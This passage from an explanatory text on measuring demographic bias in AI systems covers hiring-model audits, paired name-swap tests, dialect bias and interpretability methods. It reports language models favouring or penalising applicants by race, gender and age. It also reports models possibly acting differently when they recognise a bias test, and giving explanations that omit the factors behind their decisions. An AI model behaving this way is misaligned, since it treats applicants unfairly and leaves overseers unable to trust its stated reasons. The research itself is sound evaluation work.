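The survey also measured perceptions, not actual rates. The American answers correlated at 0.95 with official statistics on occupations. In India the correlation was only 0.42, although it was 0.89 for formal occupations such as doctor and teacher. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the low Indian correlation to informal work, where official surveys tend to miss women. If they are right, the Indian answers may be closer to the truth than the official statistics.

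### Disparities in four million job applications

When a system makes decisions, evaluators usually compare how often it selects people from each group. American guidelines on employment discrimination use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference in selection rates is also statistically significant, and this can prompt an investigation.

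*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Models built by one company, pymetrics, then determined whether to recommend each applicant. Each position drew about 2,400 applications on average, so employers probably rejected most of the people who were not recommended.

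With all the applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the test, as the company's own researchers had reported. But pooling can hide differences that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With made-up numbers:

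| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are identical, but the finance job fails the test. Pooling had the opposite effect at Berkeley, where it produced a gap between men and women that disappeared within departments.

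Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, excluding those with too few applicants who had stated their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions tested and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

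These figures are corrected for the failures that testing hundreds of positions would produce by chance. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid most of the problem, except in architecture and engineering. How positions are grouped matters in practice because New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers.

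About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact. Their data also came from only one company, whose games may work differently from software that reads résumés.

### Why a disparity does not reveal its source

For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The recorded outcome was therefore whether someone worked for the employer, not how well they did the job. If the employer had rarely hired Black applicants, the model could have learned ways of playing the games that are common among its mostly White staff but irrelevant to the work. The same impact ratio could also arise if the staff share an ability that the job requires and that fewer Black applicants had had the chance to develop.

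Bommasani and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They also couldn't observe whom the same employers would have chosen without the software. Without that comparison, the large disparities they found are not enough to support Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias."

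The certificate example has the same ambiguity. A system that recommended workers at the rates in the original table would have an impact ratio of 0.74 and fail the test in any of the three worlds. The ratio doesn't show whether the system responds to the group marker, but changing only that marker on a single application would.

### What the reference rate leaves open

A real rate can itself result from discrimination. If only 5% of workers in a trade are women because employers have kept women out, a model that estimates 5% will match the labour statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore treat those statistics as a description, not as a standard that models should meet.

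A model's group differences can match the real rates in one population and contradict them in another. Kazemi and colleagues found that people in the United States strongly associate secretaries with women, while people in India associate them with men. A model that represents nine in ten secretaries as women might be roughly right about the United States but wrong about the direction of the difference in India. Similarly, a model that represents women as younger than men shows a difference that is absent from the American workforce but present among the people on IMDb.

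Even a perfect match with real rates doesn't show whether a model has learned what causes the group differences. In the certificate example, the model that uses only group membership and the model that uses the certificate would both have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, but their forecasts would differ if a subsidy led more people in B to get certificates.

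## Changing the group marker and measuring the effect

An evaluator can test whether a system responds to a group marker by giving it the same case twice and changing only the marker. Researchers call this a paired test or, when the cases are job applications, a correspondence experiment. It works on any system the evaluator can run with edited inputs, including commercial language models whose internals are secret.

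### Running a paired test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect cases like the ones the system will handle.
2. Make two versions of each case that differ only in the marker.
3. Run the two versions separately, several times each if the system's answers vary.
4. Count the cases in which the decision changes, in each direction.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for 6,006 real job postings. The Black and White applicants in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only their names differ.

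Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 pairs through a hiring model, which accepts 300 applicants under marker A and 270 under marker B:

| | Accepted under B | Rejected under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted under A | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Rejected under A | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The effect of the marker is 30 acceptances in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with the same decision under both markers don't favour either group. If the marker made no systematic difference, the other 90 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

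(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time. If the evaluator had compared two unrelated sets of 1,000 applicants, with the same 300 and 270 acceptances, the equivalent statistic would have been about 2.2, and chance would produce a value that large about 14% of the time. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the strength of a résumé affects both versions equally.

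McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent. If all 1,000 pairs use the same two names, the evaluator has learned only about those two names, no matter how many résumés they appear on.

Language models can also give different answers to the same text, and small edits of any kind can change their answers. To measure this, the evaluator can swap one A name for another. If 80 decisions in 1,000 change after that swap, most of the 90 changes in the main test probably have little to do with the group. The 60 to 30 split would still be evidence of a group effect.

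### An experiment on the model

Because the evaluator sets the marker, no hidden common cause can link it with the rest of the application. The test therefore measures the effect of an intervention, do(marker = B), on this model and these cases. Comparing selection rates among real applicants can't isolate that effect, because the applicants differ in other ways, and the comparison may also be too noisy. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a team that found the standard adverse impact ratio too imprecise for firm conclusions and instead changed names and pronouns in application materials.

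Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications to measure discrimination. A model is easier to test than an employer, because a researcher can run the same résumé through it under two different names without the first run affecting the second.

The test edits a name without changing anyone's schooling or income, and it doesn't settle whether race or sex can be varied alone. It also can't detect unequal treatment that comes through other inputs, such as the certificate.

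### Explicit answers and implicit associations

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their opinion, from implicit bias, which appears in their associations and choices. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar difference in eight language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

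GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. When a question about social groups lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also treated groups almost identically on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good and bad words. They gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels beside each word. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

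In a test of whether such associations affect decisions, each model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to different roles. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but it tended to assign a management workshop to Ben and a wedding workshop to Julia. The decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the effects were weaker than in the word test. Some decisions went against the usual stereotype, favouring gay candidates.

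These results show that passing an explicit test is weak evidence that a model doesn't use stereotypes. But the word test forces a choice between two groups, so a faint association can determine every answer. In the decision test, the model wrote the profiles itself, so Ben's and Julia's may have differed in more than the name. A paired test with fixed résumés provides better evidence of how much a marker matters when the model also has information about the individual.

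### Résumés in 98 occupations

*Automating Inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) studied models that write résumés and models that assess them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random and measured differences in the writing separately from differences in the later assessment.

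The average gender gap in the assessment scores was close to zero, but women did worse in some mostly male occupations and better in some mostly female ones. These differences cancelled out in the average, as the opposite disparities did in the warehouse and finance example. In the 1,000-pair test, a 45 to 45 split would also give an effect and a McNemar statistic of zero, even if all the pairs favouring A came from one occupation and all those favouring B from another.

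The gaps within occupations were small. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré puts the difference in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. The gap in recommended pay averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Small differences matter more when a system applies a cut-off. In occupations where women make up less than 10% of the workforce, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 points lower.

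This pattern resembles the use of a base rate, but the base rate is for the wrong quantity. The share of women in an occupation measures who does the job, not how well a woman with a particular résumé would do it. Lowering her score because few women work in the occupation treats the first as evidence of the second, which is a mistake even if the model has the share exactly right.

Instructions didn't reliably remove the gaps. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral had little effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

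### Preferences for women and Black applicants

Many paired tests have found that language models favour groups usually considered disadvantaged. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two suitable CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, then swapped the names and asked again. Every model chose the female-named candidate more often across 70 professions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, also found slightly higher ratings for women and for non-White candidates.

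Other studies have produced conflicting results. Using 332,044 real job postings, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked several mid-sized open models whether to invite an equally qualified man or woman to interview. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found discrimination, especially against Black men.

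The studies may disagree partly because they asked the models to do different things. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job descriptions. The direction can change even within one study. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) put names and pronouns on 120 real résumés and asked seven models separately about hiring, qualifications and pay. The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The overall pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar, and these models are now old.

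Bai and colleagues' results are also compatible with a preference for Black applicants. When GPT-4 had to place a Black candidate and a White candidate in two jobs, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for secretary and the White candidate for executive. A model that does this can still favour the Black candidate when the two compete for the same job.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preferences for women and non-White candidates come from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases. If so, the models have not simply absorbed a prejudice from their training text. Testing this requires comparing the same models before and after post-training.

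### Biases shared across models

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made that comparison for ten families of open models. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview. They kept one applicant fixed as a rival and gave the other every combination of two races, two genders and two age ranges. Names signalled race and gender, and the graduation date signalled age. They ran each version 20 times and listed the rival first in half of the runs, because models may favour whichever applicant comes first. With 76 occupations and ten prompts for each, this came to 121,600 calls per model.

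The models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. After post-training, being older lowered the chance of an interview by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, depending on the model. This penalty was larger than before post-training in eight of the ten model families, and 3.6 points larger on average.

Post-training also raised the chances of Black and female applicants by an average of 1 to 1.5 points, but a few models accounted for much of this. Without the Gemma and Granite models, the shift in favour of Black applicants almost disappeared. These two families had favoured White applicants by about 7 points before post-training, and treated the two groups almost equally afterwards. Post-training mostly removed their preference for White applicants rather than creating one for Black applicants, which only partly supports the idea that developers overcorrected.

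Bone and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when many employers use models with similar biases. Earlier research on large American employers found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a callback by 2.1 percentage points on average, but that the effect varied widely between employers. An applicant whom one employer treated unfairly could therefore hope for better treatment from another, but would have less reason to if every employer's software had the same bias.

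They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of favouring the rival, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the models before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

Most of this increase came from post-trained models paying more attention to skills, degrees and job titles, which made them agree more often about which applicant was the better match, and not from shared biases about groups. But better matching can't explain the differences between groups, because Bone and colleagues gave every group the same qualifications. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants in the older range and 14.5% for those in the younger range.

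A similar problem may exist outside the laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues studied the pymetrics hiring games and found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The applicants differed in many ways besides group, so this finding does not measure the effect of a group marker.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that what they learned about older workers is true. The ten families may have learned from much of the same text and similar post-training data, so their results can't be treated as independent.

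### What a name also signals

A paired test changes a marker, and a marker can carry more than one message. Names can suggest social class and age as well as race and gender. Suppose a model ignores race but accepts 30% of applicants whose names suggest a well-off family and 27% of the others:

| | Name suggests a well-off family | Name suggests a poorer family |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 27% |
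| Group B | 30% | 27% |

If the evaluator happens to choose names from the top left for A and the bottom right for B, the test will show a 3-point racial effect that doesn't exist.

An evaluator can detect this problem by comparing names within a group. If the model's decisions vary as much between two A names as between A and B names, race is probably not the main thing it responds to. Using many names and matching them for class and age reduces the problem. Bone and colleagues used 500 names for each combination of race and gender, which makes it less likely that a few unusual names produced their results. But a large list doesn't help if nearly all the names for one group suggest lower income.

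An evaluator can also state the group directly. Gerszberg and colleagues added pronouns such as "(she/her)" to gender-neutral names. In the résumé study, names and explicit statements of gender didn't always produce the same pattern, so an evaluator should try both.

Graduation dates pose the same problem. An applicant who graduated 25 years ago but lists the same experience as a recent graduate may seem to have progressed slowly or left out some jobs. Part of the age penalty that Bone and colleagues measured could therefore be a reasonable response to the rest of the résumé. Adding suitable experience for the missing years would help, but the two versions would then differ in more than age.

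### Wording and dialect

Removing the explicit marker doesn't always remove the information. In the résumé study, a classifier still identified the applicant's assigned gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers deleted direct references to it, because the language models had written differently about men and women. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, asked a model to suggest jobs for candidates and found a significant gender difference in the adjectives it used but not in the job titles.

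A paired test can understate a system's response to a group when the rest of the text also indicates the group. If a résumé already reads like a typical woman's, putting a man's name at the top gives the model conflicting evidence about gender. The evaluator can check for this by training a classifier to predict the group from the text with the name removed. If the classifier does much better than chance, changing the name isn't enough to change the group that the résumé indicates.

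One remedy is to change every gendered word in the document. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* describes how researchers made gender-swapped versions of the care records of 617 older people and compared the summaries that language models wrote from them. In the PNAS study, giving the model specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the résumés it generated.

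Dialect can produce effects that naming a race does not. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on texts in African American English and texts with the same meaning in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and convicted them in 69% of hypothetical trials, compared with 62% for speakers of standard American English. When the prompts named Black people directly, some of the same models described them much more positively.

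An evaluator who tested only stated race would have missed this. Testing both stated race and dialect on the same decision would reveal the difference. A dialect can also suggest region, education or informality, so the evaluator should compare it with other non-standard dialects. If the model penalises all of them equally, race is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An employer might also consider standard English relevant to some written work, but it is not relevant to a verdict in a trial.

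### When the test itself affects the answer

A model may behave differently if the prompt looks like a test of bias. Gerszberg and colleagues, who had expected the models to favour men, speculate that a model might overcompensate when it detects a risk of answering in a biased way. Their experiments couldn't confirm this.

Showing a model two résumés together that differ only in the name makes the test obvious. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* notes that models preferred women when comparing candidates directly, but that ratings were closer to equal when models assessed each résumé on its own. Rozado also found a stronger preference for women after adding an explicit gender field to the résumés.

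These results are consistent with models recognising the test, but there are simpler explanations. An explicit field is a clearer signal of gender than a name. Direct comparisons can also expose preferences too small to show up in ratings. Suppose a model's underlying estimates are 7.4 for a woman and 7.3 for an equally qualified man. If it scores in whole numbers, both get a 7, but the model picks the woman in every direct comparison.

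An evaluator can check whether the model recognizes the test by making the marker more or less conspicuous and seeing whether the effect shrinks or reverses, and by reading any reasoning the model produces for mentions of a test. Recognition is less likely when the documents are realistic and each conversation contains only one version. The evaluator should also test the system in the format the employer will use, since a preference that appears only in direct comparisons will not matter to an employer who scores applicants one by one.

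### Why a changed output need not be a stereotype

Even a clean test with a large effect doesn't show why the model responded to the marker. The marker may carry real information about the outcome. For example, a model that predicts who has a disease should respond to age if the disease becomes more common with age.

Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BELIEFSIM*, asked language models to predict whether a person would believe a news claim, given the person's gender, age, education or the type of area they lived in. They then switched the person to the other group and counted how often the prediction changed. Some changes could be correct, because people in different groups sometimes believe different things. The researchers therefore repeated the test on claims that the two groups had judged alike. Knowing a person's group couldn't help predict their answer to these claims, so a model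 that changed its prediction was relying on a shortcut, a feature that happens to predict the outcome elsewhere.

Llama and DeepSeek models changed their predictions much more often than Mistral and Qwen models. Predictions changed most often when the group marker was education or living in a rural or urban area. Borah and colleagues trained models in two stages, first on survey data about groups' beliefs and then on individual judgements, and the rate of changed predictions on this check then fell to almost zero. They caution that changed predictions aren't always due to stereotypes, and that a model with few changes may still treat groups unfairly through other inputs.

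The evaluator can also add information about the individual and see whether the effect of the marker shrinks. In the employer's records, group doesn't help predict ratings once certificate status is included. If the model is given certificate status and still lowers its estimate when the marker changes from A to B, the average ratings can't justify the change. If the effect disappears, this suggests that the model had used the group as a stand-in for the certificate.

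## Tracing the internal features behind a prediction

A paired test can show that changing a group marker changes the output, but not how. An evaluator who can run the model on their own computers can also look at its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of these numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers.

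With access to a model's internals, an evaluator can check whether the model has inferred a person's group from clues that nobody thought to edit. They can also change the information inside the model instead of rewriting the text. Outsiders can do this only with models that developers have released in full, which excludes most leading commercial systems.

### Reading information and removing it

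Probing tests whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, such as a person's group. The evaluator records the activations for people whose group is known, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from the activations. Ablation tests whether the model uses the information. The evaluator sets part of the activations to zero or a neutral value and measures how the output changes.

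Suppose the employer's model calculates two internal numbers for each worker: c, which is 1 for certificate holders and 0 for everyone else, and g, which is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of A. Its prediction is:

chance of success = 30% + 40% × c + 0% × g

| Internal number | How often a probe identifies the group | Average predictions for A and B after setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
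| g | 100% | 62% and 46% (unchanged) |
| c | 70% | 30% and 30% |

A probe can recover group membership perfectly from feature g, but removing g has no effect because the model multiplies it by zero. A probe on c, which encodes certificate status, is right only 70% of the time, classifying certificate holders as A and everyone else as B. Removing c closes the entire gap between the groups. That result doesn't show that c was a stereotype, because the model already gave the same prediction to everyone with the same certificate status. An ablation that reduces a group difference may have removed useful information that correlates with group.

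Ablation can also miss information that the model uses. If a model stores group membership as the same positive number in two places and relies on whichever is larger, setting one to zero doesn't change the prediction. The evaluator would have to remove both to see the effect.

### Splitting activations into features

Real models rarely have a number as easy to interpret as g, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models give each concept its own pattern across many numbers, which lets them represent more concepts than they have numbers.

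A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to find such patterns, which they call features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it works. The autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as a sum of patterns d, each multiplied by a strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises the sum of the strengths, so that most strengths are zero for any given word. For example, suppose x is (3, 4) and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce x exactly by combining the first pattern at strength 3 with the second at strength 4, or by using only the third at strength 5. The second option has a lower penalty because its strengths total 5 rather than 7. Researchers then read the texts in which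 each feature is strongest and name the feature.

The penalty favours simple descriptions, which may not match the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two tests, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but found only 7–9% of the true features. They mostly missed the rarer ones, so an autoencoder might have no feature for a small social group even if the model represents that group.

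On activations from real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones. For example, their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for those of fully trained autoencoders. A feature's sensible-looking name is therefore weak evidence that it matches a concept the model uses.

### A race feature in clinical notes

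In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used all of these methods on two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They first had to rename some features for medical use. For example, a feature that a public database described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active in notes about replacing heart valves.

They then trained a probe to predict whether hospital patients were Black or white from their discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but one feature in each model carried information about the patient's race. In the larger model, this feature was stronger for a randomly chosen Black patient than for a randomly chosen white patient 72% of the time. It responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

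Ahsan and Wallace next increased the strength of the feature, a technique called steering, while asking the models whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

The feature can therefore affect the output, but steering may push it well beyond its usual level. To find out how much the models normally rely on it, Ahsan and Wallace removed it. In the smaller model's made-up stories about patients with cocaine abuse, this reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%. But in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from clinical notes, removing all the race features they had found changed the models' leaning towards "yes" or "no" by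 less than 3%. Adding a stated race to the same notes did shift the answers, so the models were using race in some way that removing these features didn't prevent. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many features in these tasks and mixed with medical concepts.

### Removing bias while keeping recognition

A model may need to recognise that a name is probably Hispanic or female, for instance when translating, even if it shouldn't use this to guess someone's job. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, investigated whether ablation could remove stereotypes without damaging recognition. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and they gave it five tasks:

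- matching names with races
- matching names with genders
- matching occupations with races
- matching occupations with genders
- matching occupations with levels of education

Each prompt listed eight names or occupations and asked the model to write a label after each one. The name tasks measured recognition, and the occupation tasks measured bias. The bias score compares the share P of answers with each label to a reference share R:

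bias = Σ P × log(P ÷ R)

The score is zero when the two match. The reference was an equal split between the labels for race and gender, and it came from official American statistics for education.

Shan and Mueller used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and chose the top 100 in each layer by one of two main methods. Attribution looks for features that affect the answer. It estimates how much the log-probability of the model's answer would change if a feature were set to zero:

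effect = log P(answer) − log P(answer | do(feature = 0))

Calculating this separately for every feature would be slow, so they approximated it. Correlation identifies features that tend to be active when a particular label appears, whether or not they affect the answer.

| Task used to choose the features | Method | Names recognised correctly | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and races | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34% |
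| Names and races | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +24% |
| Occupations and races | Correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11% |
| Names and genders | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6% |
| Occupations and education | Attribution | | +75% |
| Occupations and education | Correlation | | −31% |

For race, removing features chosen by attribution reduced the bias score by a third and lowered recognition by two points. Removing features chosen by correlation worked much less well, as the example with g and c suggests, because a feature can accompany a label without producing the stereotype. The small improvement for gender came from a few occupations, such as cook and CEO, and nearly all the others stayed the same.

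Education showed the opposite pattern. After the attribution-based ablation, the model gave "bachelor" as the education level for every teacher, whereas before it had given "master" a quarter of the time. Shan and Mueller think removing these features made the model default to the most common answer.

They also tested the gender features on sentences in which a pronoun contradicts the stereotype for an occupation. Attribution-based ablation of the features raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, which suggests that the features also affect predictions outside the word lists.

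Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition depend on separate mechanisms, but other results make this less certain. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation increased racial bias and reduced recognition. A general mechanism for racial stereotypes should not depend so heavily on word order. The most influential features responded to text such as dates, technical language and computer code. Shan and Mueller interpret these as signs of formal writing that the model associates with certain groups, but the features might also help the model produce answers in general. Removing features chosen by attribution often made the output less fluent.

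The bias score for race and gender also counts any departure from an equal split as bias. A model that matched the real workforce exactly would still score as biased, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more accurate.

### Neutralising race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with a different kind of edit in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

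Meta's description of its culture mentions people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this preference. But the differences were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity.

To remove the differences, they worked out the direction u in which the average activations for two groups differ, and the midpoint b between the groups along that direction. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint:

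new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u. If one group averages 2 and the other averages 6, the edit sets everyone's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit in every layer of four open models. The remaining differences were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

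The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but listed an affiliation with a college. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using different texts, in which names or explicit statements signalled race. The edit's effect on the college results is therefore good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, although the colleges also differ in other ways.

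The results may differ from those on the clinical notes because the methods differed. Karvonen and Marks shifted the whole average difference between groups in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a handful of features, mostly in a single layer. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish which of these differences explains the results.

A model's activations can differ between demographic groups even when its decisions do not. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) measured a pattern in three models' activations that separates experts' statements from beginners'. When the models screened 111 résumés for an IT job, the strength of this pattern differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not. Steering Gemma-2-2B with the pattern raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering in the opposite direction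 lowered it to 25%.

Fuentes and Mueller see this as a hidden bias that could surface under other conditions. They may be right, but the effect of a large artificial change doesn't show that the much smaller natural differences between groups affect anyone's chances of acceptance. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on the expertise pattern than accepted ones.

### Finding shortcuts and checking that the model uses them

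An evaluator may not know which features to look for. *UNMASK* automates the search for text classifiers, in three main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label, both in the data used to find them and in separate data.
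3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning relevant to the task, and the evaluator measures how the classifier's prediction changes.

The last step changes the text instead of the activations, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. Like probing and ablation, it still distinguishes information that is present from information the model uses.

*UNMASK* first applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It selected ten patterns that predicted the answers in the training data. The BERT classifier relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar classifier, relied on only six. Neither relied on the pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second.

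In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, six of the ten selected patterns were mentions of groups by race, religion or sexual orientation. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's estimated probability that a comment was toxic by 49 percentage points, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43. These figures probably overstate the effect of the terms themselves. When a comment contained several patterns, the edit was meant to remove all of them, so some of the drop may come from deleting an insult in the same comment. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still relied on nine of the ten.

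Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" were the pattern with the largest effect, at 67 points. *UNMASK* lists this pattern as spurious too, although insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The check can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person has to judge whether the classifier should use it.

The patterns also helped repair the classifier. Retraining only BERT's final layer on examples balanced across the patterns and labels raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59% to 72%. The earlier layers did not change, so they already contained information that the original final layer had used poorly.

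### Whether stated reasons mention the group

Many language models can write out their reasoning before answering. This text is easier to study than activations, but it may leave out what influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from three commercial models in settings where interview rates differed by race or gender, and found no mention of either. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name suggested a different group, and found no acknowledgement in its reasoning that race or gender was a factor. When Ahsan and Wallace steered models towards representing a patient as Black, none of the explanations for the belligerence ratings mentioned race.

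Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions more broadly in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave applications for jobs, loans and university places to seven models from 2025. A language model suggested factors that might matter, then rewrote each application to add or remove one. The researchers reported a factor if it significantly changed decisions but the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

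All the reported gender effects favoured women, and all the racial effects favoured minority applicants. Most were between 2 and 6 percentage points. In one pair of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision after an edit to a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without citing religion in either. An evaluator who read only one explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

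Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the loan, and the method counted this as a mention. A model could write such a disclaimer and still let the background affect its decision, so an evaluator has to compare decisions as well as read the reasons.

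An unmentioned factor may still be legitimate. For example, some models favoured loan applications written in better English or a more formal tone, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave users of their method to decide whether such factors are legitimate.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose an evaluator finds a certificate feature in the employer's model, and removing it lowers the prediction for certificate holders from 70% to 30%. The evaluator then knows that the certificate raises the model's prediction. But the result would be the same in the training, family-money and favouritism worlds, because all three produce the same records and therefore the same model.

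The race feature in the clinical notes raises a similar problem. It responded to pregnancy-related high blood pressure, which is more common among Black patients, as well as to cocaine use and incarceration. Its activations don't show which of these associations match real rates, let alone why the rates differ, so an evaluator needs evidence about patients from outside the model.

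## Testing the model in new settings

Evidence from outside the model can come from other settings, meaning other populations, places or periods (known in machine learning as domains or environments). A causal relation should persist when other conditions change, while a shortcut should fail once whatever linked it to the outcome changes.

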